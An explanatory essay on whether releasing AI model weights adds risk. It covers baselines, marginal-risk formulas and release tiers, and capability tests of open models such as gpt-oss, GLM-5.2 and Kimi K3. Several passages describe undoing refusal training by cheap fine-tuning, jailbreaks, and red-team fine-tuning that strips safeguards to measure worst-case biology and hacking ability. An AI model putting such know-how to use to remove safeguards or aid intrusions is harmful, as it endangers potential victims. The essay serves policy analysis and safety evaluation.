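# Does the effect of releasing AI model weights depend on the model and the context?

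## Open weights, closed access and the meaning of a marginal effect

The working part of an AI model, whether it writes text, draws pictures or speaks, is a very long list of numbers called its weights. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model an open-weight model. Others keep the weights on their own computers, or a partner's, and let people use the model only as a service; such a model is closed. A developer cannot take back published weights, and governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether releasing them does more harm than good. Much of the disagreement is about what people can do after a release that they could not do before it.

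The dispute is live because the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI. Governments are debating limits on open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second committee of the US House warned in November that Chinese open-weight models are spreading through American companies. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) finds that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness against control.

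### Weights, services and fine-tuning

The software that runs a language model converts the user's text into numbers and puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions, with the weights as the multipliers. The result is a probability for each word fragment that could come next. The software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Image generators and speech models use similar arithmetic to produce other kinds of output.

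Training sets the values of the weights. The developer's software runs an example through the model, measures the error in the output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. For a large language model, it does this over trillions of word fragments. A 2024 study of open-weight models by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) treats the weights as the record of what a model learned in training. Anyone with the weights and a program to run them has the working model and doesn't need the training data.

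People use a closed model through an app or by having their own program send requests over the internet. The model runs on machines that the provider controls, and users receive its output but not its weights. The provider can therefore log requests, filter them or close a user's account. People who download a model's weights can run it on their own laptop or on rented machines, and by default the developer does not see their requests.

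The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. At the first level, nobody outside the company can use the model. At the second, people can use it through an app, as with the image generator Midjourney. At the third, outside programs can call it, and at the fourth, customers can also adapt it through the provider. The fifth level is downloadable weights, and the last two add the training data and code, with or without restrictions on use. Many people call every downloadable model "open source", but some don't meet the usual standard for open-source software. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with a restrictive licence and without their training code.

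Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples to change what it does. Because it starts from weights that already work, it needs far less data and computing power than the original training. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training Meta's Llama 2 family took about $6 million of computing at early-2024 prices. Leading models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. By comparison, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner put the cost of undoing the safety training of one of the most capable open-weight models, a recent one by the Chinese developer Zhipu, at a few thousand dollars.

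The price is so low because refusal is a learned response, stored in the same weights as the model's grammar, and a little more training on examples of compliance can overwrite it. Closed models are vulnerable too. Some providers let customers fine-tune through the service, and users of any model can try a "jailbreak", a prompt worded to get past the safeguards. But the provider of a closed model can add filters that users can't remove, and can fix a weakness for everyone at once.

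### Five properties, one voice

Kapoor and colleagues attribute five properties to open weights: broader access, greater customisability, local use, no way to recall released weights, and weak monitoring. None of these is good or bad in itself. For example, a speech model that reads any text aloud in a voice copied from a short recording could help a woman about to lose her voice to illness go on speaking in it, but it could also help a swindler phone a pensioner in her grandson's voice.

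If a model's weights are open, a clinic with no software budget can get the model, and so can a scammer whom a paid service has turned away. Restrictions on who may download the weights seldom hold. Meta tried to limit its first LLaMA model to approved users, but the weights leaked within weeks, in March 2023. Lack of skill and the cost of hardware do still hold some people back.

Because the model can be customised, a speech therapist with some technical help can fine-tune it on a regional accent or a language that the developer left out. A scammer can use the same method to remove the model's refusal to imitate named people, or a spoken notice that the voice is artificial. Both can also shrink the model by storing each weight less precisely, remove parts of it, or merge it with another model.

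Running the model locally lets the clinic keep the patient's recordings on site, which matters where law or decency restricts sharing them. It also lets the swindler keep the stolen recording of the grandson in the flat.

Microsoft's VibeVoice is an example of the fourth property. The model, released on 25 August 2025, turns text into up to 90 minutes of speech with as many as four speakers. Eleven days later Microsoft took the code down because, according to the notice on the project page (Microsoft, *VibeVoice*, 2025), it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". Other users then put copies of the model back up on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Bengio and colleagues still regard removal from the main hosting sites as a significant barrier to casual misuse, though not to a determined person who finds a copy elsewhere. A developer also cannot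 make everyone who holds a copy install a fix. For the woman who has lost her voice, the model's main advantage is that nobody can retire it, as closed developers regularly do with their products. Scientists who want to repeat an old experiment on the same model benefit in the same way.

Models that people run locally are hard to monitor. If a swindler places a thousand calls with a downloaded model, no provider can spot the pattern and close the account. A dissident who disguises her voice in a broadcast needs that same lack of records, and *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2026) defends open weights on such grounds. Some monitoring is still possible, because many people run open-weight models on commercial hosting services, which know which model they are serving and could cooperate with its developer. For closed models, Kapoor and colleagues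 write only that developers can restrict misuse "in theory".

All five properties describe what people *can* do with a model, which may differ from what they actually do. For example, published weights let outsiders check a model for bias, but nobody is obliged to check, and tracing a bias to its origin requires the training data, which most open-weight developers do not release. Open developers also lack the logs of user conversations that help closed developers improve their products. Possible harms may not occur either, since a swindler who could use the speech model may prefer the telephone script that already works.

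### Added risk and small risk

This is where the marginal effect comes in. The marginal effect of a release is the harm or benefit that it adds to what would have happened without it:

*marginal effect = outcome with the release − outcome without the release*

The second term is the baseline, the world without the release. It can be a world where people have only web search and older software, one where they also have closed models, or one where last year's open-weight models are already on thousands of hard drives. Nobody can observe the baseline directly once the release has happened, so every claim about a marginal effect rests partly on a guess about it.

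In the standard example, from Kapoor and colleagues, open language models can produce accurate information about viruses capable of causing a pandemic, but so can a search engine. An alarming answer from a model therefore shows little about the marginal effect of open weights until someone compares it with what the same person could have found online. Comparisons with closed models need equal care, because the baseline is the closed model as it actually is, including any weaknesses in its safeguards.

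The choice of baseline can determine the answer before anyone collects data. The same speech model adds a great deal to what a swindler can do if the baseline is a human impressionist, less if it is a closed voice service that checks poorly for consent, and almost nothing if it is an earlier open speech model of nearly the same quality.

"Marginal risk" here means the risk that a release adds, which can be any size. Readers often take it to mean "small risk", because in ordinary English a marginal matter is a minor one. Suppose a country has 10,000 voice scams a year, and a release raises the number to 10,100. The problem is large, but the release added only 1% to it. Now suppose a release raises another kind of fraud from 20 cases a year to 2,020. The total is about a fifth as large, but the release added twenty times as many cases. Severity matters as well as frequency. If a release added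 a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic that would kill ten million people, the added probability would look tiny, but the expected toll would rise by 10,000 deaths.

A small marginal effect does not show that a release is safe. NTIA uses the marginal comparison throughout its study but still warns that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another. Small increases also accumulate, as Bengio and colleagues point out. If ten successive releases each raise a risk by 5% over the release before, every developer can truthfully report a 5% increase, but the risk ends up 63% higher than at the start.

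*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two baselines for measuring marginal risk. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI, for example by assuming the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises with every release. The paper reads AI developers' safety policies as inconsistent about specifying which baseline they use. The choice can affect a company's safeguards. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), six large developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, indicate that they consider risk relative to their competitors' models. A company that does this might relax its own safeguards after a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones.

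The right baseline therefore depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to publish one more model needs to know what it would add to the models already available. Measuring the overall effect of open weights requires the older baseline, because the newer one already includes that effect.

The benefits of open weights should also be measured against what users already had. A clinic that replaces a paid speech service with a free download saves the fee and gains privacy, but it doesn't gain the full value of a speech model, since it had one before. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, lists lower costs among the benefits of open weights. This is the right kind of claim because it compares open weights with an alternative.

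### Three models

The first of three examples of open-weight models is a small image generator. Many of the prominent ones run on an iPhone or a MacBook, so all five properties apply in full to anyone with a decent phone.

The second is a mid-sized language model such as gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It has roughly 20 billion weights. At half a byte each, they take up about ten gigabytes, which is small enough for a good home computer.

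The third is Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, which came out in July 2026 and approached the performance of the best American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The investor Tom Tunguz puts its size at 2.8 trillion weights, which takes up 1.4 terabytes at the same half byte per weight. Running it locally requires a rack of specialised machines, so most people who want the model will have to rent computing power or go through a hosting company. For them, it is in practice much like a closed model with many competing providers. A government or a large criminal group can still run it in private. NTIA makes the related point that large models are more likely to sit in commercial data centres, which affects how well takedown requests and other legal measures can work.

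Size alone does not determine how dangerous each of the three is, though. When Kapoor and colleagues tried out their six-step method for assessing risk in early 2024, they found considerable marginal risk in sexual images made without the subject's consent, which small generators produce well. They found low marginal risk in the automated search for software flaws. Models have since become far better at finding such flaws, so that result may no longer hold. It still shows that the marginal risk can be considerable for one use of open weights and low for another, even when the same people assess both with the same method in the same month.

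The companies argue in more general terms. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of others signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he opposed a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". But he rejected the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he wants mandatory tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Both sides have money at stake, because Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that open ones run on. Even so, Amodei's position depends on what a model can do, as does the proposal in *Beyond the Binary* (2026) for tiers of release based on demonstrated safety.

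Either position could be right about one of the three models and wrong about another. Which position is right may also depend on how the model is used, who uses it and what baseline the release is compared with.

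## What decides how much a release adds

The method that Kapoor and colleagues used in 2024 to assess marginal risk comes from computer security, where analysts work out who might attack a system, and how, before they decide what to protect. An assessor takes one kind of misuse at a time and goes through six steps:

1. Name the threat, the people behind it and the resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
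3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily new or better defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The method includes analyzing each misuse separately. For example, finding flaws in software and writing malware both count as "cybersecurity risks", but they need separate analyses. Kapoor and colleagues complain that researchers often lump the two together.

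### Software flaws and sexual images

One of their two worked cases is the automated search for software flaws. The possible attackers range from lone hackers to states, and they had tools for this long before language models. "Fuzzers" feed a program odd input until it breaks, and Metasploit is a free kit that can be used to test defences or to break through them. Attackers also have a lasting advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to worry about all of them. But defenders can run the same tools and repair what they find, companies pay outsiders to report flaws, and a well-built network has several layers of protection.

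In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open-weight models posed a low marginal risk in automating the search for software vulnerabilities. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had done this with an open-weight model. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for this, but it was unclear whether open models powered them. New defences also looked promising. Language models had already widened the coverage of a popular fuzzer, and Google was using them to explain suspicious files.

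The other case is sexual images made without the subject's consent. Their makers are mostly individuals, or groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, who target people they know as well as celebrities. They too had older tools. They had used Photoshop for years, and by 2020 a single Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Defences were weak, because the software runs on ordinary devices and the main remedy is to remove images already posted.

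Open-weight image generators were still judged to add considerable marginal risk. A user can fine-tune one to produce images of a particular person, and once somebody shares the fine-tuned model, people with no skill can use it. Incidents with real victims had already occurred. New defences were limited because nobody could recall the released models. Platforms could crack down on the fine-tuned versions, but much of the sharing happens in anonymous or encrypted channels.

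Open weights have the same five properties in both cases, so the difference must come from the circumstances. A closed provider can refuse to make a fake nude image of a named person, and an open-weight release removes that barrier. A request to find flaws in code looks the same from a security team as from an attacker, so a closed provider is less able to block misuse and an open release removes less protection. The code tool also helps defenders, while the image generator does not help the person depicted.

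The low verdict is the less certain of the two. It rests partly on the absence of evidence in early 2024. As Kapoor and colleagues explain, it also assumes that defenders keep better access to the best tools and pay to use them, and that improving models do not upset the balance between attack and defence. For today's models, the verdict depends mostly on those assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps. The studies covered phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams and two kinds of sexual imagery. Six of the seven analyses were incomplete. They aren't necessarily wrong, but none is enough on its own to show whether open weights increased the risk. These gaps help explain why the debate had been so contentious. Researchers had examined different steps under different assumptions, then disagreed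 about the conclusion.

### What counts as an addition

In its July 2024 study, NTIA set three conditions that a risk or benefit of open weights must meet to count as marginal:

1. It is greater for models with open weights than for closed models of the same class.
2. It is greater than the risk or benefit from other technology, such as search engines, or from lesser AI models, such as those with fewer than 10 billion weights.
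3. It comes from future releases, over and above what people can do with weights that are already public.

The last condition is there because a government that restricts releases can affect only the models that are not yet out.

The conditions are hard to meet all at once, as the sexual images show. Open-weight generators added a great deal compared with Photoshop. But by NTIA's conditions, the next large image model might add very little, because generators small enough to run on a phone already do the same damage and their weights are public. These conclusions are compatible because Kapoor and colleagues compared open models as a group with older tools, whereas NTIA asked what a new restriction could still prevent.

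NTIA conceded that its conditions are hard to apply. Most research covers models that have already been released. This provides a baseline but shows little about what an unreleased model would add, so the evidence that would justify a restriction may be available only after the release. NTIA concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence, compare it with set thresholds, and act if a model crossed them.

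### A formula, with invented numbers

A simple formula shows how the baseline affects the result:

*added harm = would-be attackers × (success rate with the release − success rate with their best alternative) × damage per success*

Suppose that 1,000 people attempt a certain fraud each year. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) With web search and older software, 2% of them succeed. With a new open-weight model, 5% do. The release then adds 1,000 × 3%, or 30 successful frauds a year, and if each costs its victim $10,000, the added harm is $300,000. The result changes if the attackers already had a model just as good:

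| What attackers have without the release | Successes without it | Successes with it | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search and older software | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| An equal open-weight model | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| An equal closed model that blocks 90% of the misuse | 23 | 50 | 27 |
| An equal closed model that blocks 20% of the misuse | 44 | 50 | 6 |

In the third row, the closed provider blocks 900 of the 1,000 attackers. Those 900 fall back on their old methods, and 2% of them, or 18, succeed. Of the 100 who get through, 5 succeed, for a total of 23. When an equally capable closed model is available, the release adds the original 30 multiplied by the share of attackers the closed provider blocks. That is 27 when the provider blocks 90% and 6 when it blocks 20%. A release therefore looks less harmful when closed providers are worse at stopping misuse.

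In the example, the provider blocks people at random, but skilled attackers probably get past filters more often than beginners do. The release therefore adds less than the table shows if the model mostly helps skilled attackers, because more of them already had access, and adds more if the model mostly helps beginners.

It also assumes that the release changes nothing except the success rate. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a fuller version in which AI can also raise the number of attacks and the damage from each:

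*added harm = (attacks × success rate × damage, with AI) − (attacks × success rate × damage, without AI)*

They add up the result over every type of attack. In the fraud example, suppose the model makes the work so easy that 500 more people try it, and that each success now brings in $12,000. There are then 75 successes costing $900,000, compared with 20 costing $200,000. The added harm is $700,000, more than twice what the simple formula gives.

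Real-world numbers are much harder to find. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends first estimating the risk in a world without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports, and having a specialist review every scenario. For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of $500 billion in damage a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose most of the other values themselves as illustrations, including those for the effect of open release. For now, the formula is most useful for identifying which values people disagree about.

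The matching formula for benefits is:

*added benefit = would-be users × (success rate with the release − success rate with their best alternative) × value per success*

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 clinics want software that turns speech in a regional language into patient notes. If 10% can get it to work with a paid closed service and 25% can with a downloadable model that they can fine-tune, the release adds 150 clinics. The 100 that had already managed only save the fee and gain some privacy, and those benefits have to be counted separately. If the closed service is trained on the language and its price is cut, most of the 150 no longer count as gains from the release.

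Neither formula shows whether the benefit to 150 clinics outweighs the harm from 30 frauds. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot weigh benefits against risks, leaves out what is lost by not releasing a model, and covers only known kinds of harm. Bengio and colleagues write that the benefits may outweigh the added risk when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous, but that this depends on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate.

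### What moves the numbers

The model's ability matters most at the step where attackers usually fail. When an attack requires several steps in a row, Anterola and colleagues multiply the chances of success at each step. Suppose the fraud has two easy steps, which each work half the time, and a hard one that works 8% of the time. This gives the 2% in the example. A model that makes one easy step certain raises the total to 4%, while a model that improves only the hard step, from 8% to 20%, raises it to 5%. A model that does very well on a test of the easy steps can therefore add less than one that helps modestly with the hard step. Help with one method of attack also adds less when attackers can already succeed by another.

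How much a release adds depends on what the model can do with its safeguards removed. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend measuring what a well-resourced group could get the model to do by fine-tuning it. They cite evidence that the gap in ability between models with and without safeguards widens as models get larger. Concordia AI, a social enterprise focused on AI safety, wrote the framework with Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), a Chinese developer that releases open-weight models.

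Hardware limits who can use those weights privately. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, distinguish between releasing a model and making it accessible. Access in their sense has three parts: the computing resources and money a user needs, the technical skill, and how useful the model is to that person once it runs. They compared two open-weight and two closed models that were among the best in early 2025. All four have since fallen well behind, but the pattern is instructive. Prices are in US dollars per million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write:

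| Model | Weights | Chips needed to run it privately | Price, input / output | Languages listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | open | at least $200,000 | 5 / 16 | 8 |
| DeepSeek v3 | open | about $256,000 | 0.27 / 1.10 | about 70 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | closed | not possible | 10 / 30 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | closed | not possible | 3 / 15 | 13 |

The two open-weight models, Llama and DeepSeek, differ more than their shared openness would suggest. Llama cost slightly more to use through a hosting company than Claude did through Anthropic, and it had fewer listed languages than either closed model. DeepSeek was far cheaper than all the others and had the most listed languages. Users could reach all four models through a ready-made chat page and fine-tune them in some form. Only the two closed models accepted images as input.

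For most people, the two large open-weight models were just two more online services, as Kimi K3 is now. However, Solaiman and colleagues note that an 8-billion-weight model derived from DeepSeek's work would run on a personal computer.

Skill limits use as well, though less than one might hope. Tse and colleagues sort users into four tiers:

- ordinary users, who take a model as it is and copy published tricks for getting round its refusals;
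- skilled developers, who can fine-tune it with public tools on a single machine;
- professional teams, who can retrain and re-engineer it thoroughly;
- well-resourced groups, with money, data and computing power comparable to a developer's.

People in one tier can use work done by another. A professional team can strip out the safeguards and publish the result, which an ordinary user can then download without knowing how to remove them. Convenient interfaces have a similar effect. According to Solaiman and colleagues, apps built on top of image generators let people with no technical knowledge, some of them minors, make sexual images of others. Both raise the formula's count of would-be attackers who can use the release at all.

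Some defences work no matter which model the attacker used. A spam filter, for example, can stop a phishing email whether a person or a machine wrote it. If better filters halved both success rates in the fraud example, from 2% to 1% and from 5% to 2.5%, the release would add 15 frauds instead of 30, even with the same model and attackers. Open weights can also help to build defences, for instance by letting a hospital's security staff adapt a model to their own network. According to Tse and colleagues, whether that outweighs the help to attackers depends on whether defenders adapt faster than attackers gain access.

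### Small additions and a rising baseline

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" that the risks of openness should be judged by what a release adds to existing alternatives. But small additions accumulate, as in the earlier example of ten successive 5% increases, so limiting what each release adds may not limit the total.

Suppose the success rate in the fraud example rises from 2% to 5% as six developers, one after another, release slightly better models. Each release adds half a percentage point, or five frauds a year. A regulator that forbids any release adding more than ten frauds a year would approve all six, which together add 30, but would forbid a single release that added the same 30.

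This is the "boiling frog" problem that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes, in which total risk rises without anyone detecting it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises the concern about open weights in particular, calling it "a slippery slope" to make a release depend on how it compares with the developer's previous one. Including competitors' models in the baseline can make the problem worse, even before those models are released. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that if companies take into account the models they expect from rivals, each may behave recklessly because it thinks the others will.

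The method also divides responsibility poorly. If two developers publish equally capable models in the same week, each can truthfully say that its release adds nothing because the other model is available anyway, even though together they add 30 frauds. If every developer accepted this excuse, no one would be responsible for the total, which is a good reason for NTIA's warning that one unsafe system does not justify another.

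The baseline can also fall after the release. In the example where the closed provider blocks only 20% of misuse, releasing an equally capable open-weight model initially adds six frauds a year. A year later, the provider improves its filters and blocks 90%. Had the weights stayed private, there would now be 23 frauds a year instead of 50, so the release now adds 27. The developer may have estimated the effect correctly at the time, but that estimate is now too low, and the weights are still available.

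The marginal comparison can still be useful despite these problems, but an assessor needs two baselines, the best alternative available today and a fixed date in the past, and should report both results. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* adds that assessors should state the increase in absolute numbers, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. Bengio and colleagues still describe marginal risk as one approach to the problem in their 2026 edition, but caution that the estimates are complex and depend on context.

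### Release conditions that vary with the model

If the effect of a release depends on many things, a single rule for all open weights will be too strict for some models and too lax for others. Several recent proposals therefore tie the conditions of release to what the model can do and where people will use it. Most focus on steps taken before publication because a release is irreversible, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) stresses.

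Tse and colleagues jointly consider the model's dangerous abilities, the people who might misuse it, the setting in which it will run, and society's capacity to withstand the harm. If the risks stay acceptable even after someone strips the model's safeguards, the model falls in a green zone and the developer can publish the weights. In a yellow zone, the developer releases the model in stages or gives access only to vetted researchers. In a red zone, it suspends the release. Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Selected security partners first tested it in controlled settings, then Z.AI offered wider access through its own service, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

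Models that exceed the best closed ones also get the most intensive testing, including outside audits, while models well below them get a lighter check. This makes sense for the general-purpose models near the frontier that the framework covers. It would be a poor rule for open weights as a whole, since the image generators in the worked case were small, cheap and far below the frontier of general ability.

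*Beyond the Binary* suggests two arrangements for powerful models that are too risky to publish but valuable to science. Credentialed researchers could download the weights under security rules like those the UK Biobank uses for sharing medical data, or they could work with the model in a closed environment without receiving the weights. Downloaded weights could leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA model did.

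Anterola and colleagues express the same idea as a multiplier. Harm from a model that anyone can use through an online service counts as 1, access for approved customers brings it below 1, and open weights can push it above 1. For a model that can carry out a whole network intrusion by itself, they calculate that access would have to shrink to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added harm under $1 billion a year. That percentage depends on their illustrative values, and they present it as a target for auditors to check. If it is even roughly right, neither an ordinary public service nor a light check on customers' identities would restrict access nearly enough, and releasing the weights would be the worst option.

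The hardest condition to apply is society's capacity to withstand harm. Tse and colleagues accept that the same model may be tolerable in a country with strong cyber defences and routine screening of DNA orders, but not in one without them. A closed provider can roughly adjust for this by limiting its service to certain countries. A developer who publishes weights releases them in every country at once, so the threshold has to suit the countries least able to withstand harm.

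## Capability tests of new open models against what already exists

In a capability test, researchers give a new model and existing models the same tasks and compare the scores. A developer can run one before publishing the weights, so these tests are usually the earliest evidence of what a release would add. They help estimate two terms in the formula for added harm, the success rate with the release and the success rate with the best alternative. Estimates of the number of attackers and the damage they do must come from other sources.

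### OpenAI's worst case for gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models used to report how often a new model refused dangerous requests. That rate applies to the published version, which an attacker can modify. OpenAI's researchers therefore simulated such an attack before the company released its two gpt-oss models in August 2025 (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They trained copies of the larger model to refuse nothing and to be as capable as possible in either biology or hacking. They assumed the attacker was an expert team with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

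They compared the altered copies with three open-weight models that were already available (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, then one of OpenAI's best closed models. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of its safety policy's "High" level, at which a model would give a novice real help in making a known biological threat. An altered gpt-oss that stayed below o3 would presumably fall short of that level too.

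In biology, the altered gpt-oss was one point ahead of o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and behind it on the other three. It clearly led the other open-weight models on only one test, in which it had to work out what had gone wrong when a step in a laboratory procedure was done badly. The test used 52 procedures that scientists had written up from their own work and that could not be found online. On the remaining tests, it led the best open-weight rival slightly or not at all. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, ran four more tests and found the altered model about level with o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

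The cybersecurity tests showed less improvement. The team used "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which the solver has to break into a program to find a hidden piece of text, and five simulated computer networks. No version of gpt-oss beat o3 on any of these tests. Extra training raised the score on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error, and on the simulated networks every model, including o3, scored zero without hints. Most failures came from mismanaging time, misusing tools or dropping a promising approach too soon, and had little to do with hacking. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set.

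OpenAI's team concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to what people could do in biology but that the marginal risk was small, and the company released it. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the flaws in the test could have biased the result in either direction. The team did not give the rival open-weight models the same hostile training, so those models could probably do more than their scores show, which would mean gpt-oss adds less than the test suggested. On the other hand, the training sets were small and the tools simple, so a better-prepared attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss.

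The choice of baseline also favoured release. For biology, the team used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what a determined user could get from the closed model. If o3's safeguards stop most would-be attackers, an equally capable model that anyone can download adds more risk than the scores suggest, as in the fraud example.

### Four months behind, or seven

Newer open-weight models have since scored above zero on simulated networks. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The study measures the capability lag in hacking, which is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Its two open-weight models were GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

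Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as attacking a web application or breaking weak encryption. A technically minded beginner could do 18 of the tasks, while eight required more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

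AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Taking over the network requires 32 steps in sequence, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was released.

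The lag was longer on the long task. AISI treats that as the weaker of its findings because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The second explanation would fit what OpenAI saw in gpt-oss a year earlier.

For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. The lag has since fallen to between four and seven months, which is consistent with Epoch AI's average of four months for 2026. But a lag in months is a poor measure of the gap in ability. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and in April two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded. In June, GLM-5.2 was therefore only four months behind the closed models, but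 still far less capable at hacking than the newest of them.

Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' list prices, a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, but the extra attempts would help little if they all stalled at the same step. The saving matters more on tasks that both models can do. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek cost 28 cents.

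### One model, several answers

AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested GLM-5.2 in the same weeks. Its cyber result agrees with AISI's: CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model level with Claude Opus 4.6. On general ability, however, CAISI puts it level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. The scores differ a great deal from field to field (all are percentages):

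| Task | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning known software flaws into working attacks | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Security puzzles | 39.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Repairing faults in real software | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Science olympiad problems | 74.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| School competition mathematics | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

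In July 2026, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, was closer to the frontier in some harmless uses than in one of the most dangerous, attacking browsers. It did almost as well as frontier models on a competition mathematics test. That test is too easy to separate the models, but the gap was also modest on olympiad problems, which are hard enough to do so. In attacking a browser, GLM-5.2 could do less than half of what Mythos Preview could.

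CAISI ran the closed models with their outer filters switched off to measure their full ability. An ordinary customer would have got less out of them, at least for hacking. The table therefore compares the models fairly, but it is a less reliable guide to what attackers could obtain.

The program-rewriting task also provides a check on developers' own claims. Z.AI placed GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on this test, which CAISI wrote and has never published. Public tests tend to leak into training data, so a lag estimated from them alone can look too short.

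*Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* describes ten private hacking scenarios, one based on an account takeover at a large American bank, in which the older GLM-5.1 beat Claude Opus 4.6. This suggests there was no lag, though ten scenarios are few. In another test, the software around the model affected the result more than whether the model was open or closed. The security company Semgrep tested for a common flaw that lets one user open another user's records. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, two set-ups of Anthropic's coding tool scored 37% and 28%, and Semgrep's own purpose-built system scored 53% to 61%, according to eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*.

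### Kimi K3 reaches the end of the network

Moonshot released Kimi K3 a month after GLM-5.2, and UK AISI and CAISI tested it jointly (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On average, the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It took over the whole network in one run out of ten, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

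That one success matters more than the average suggests. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten, someone who runs it ten times has about a 65% chance of at least one complete takeover. A failed run on a simulated network only uses computing time, but on a real network it might alert the owner.

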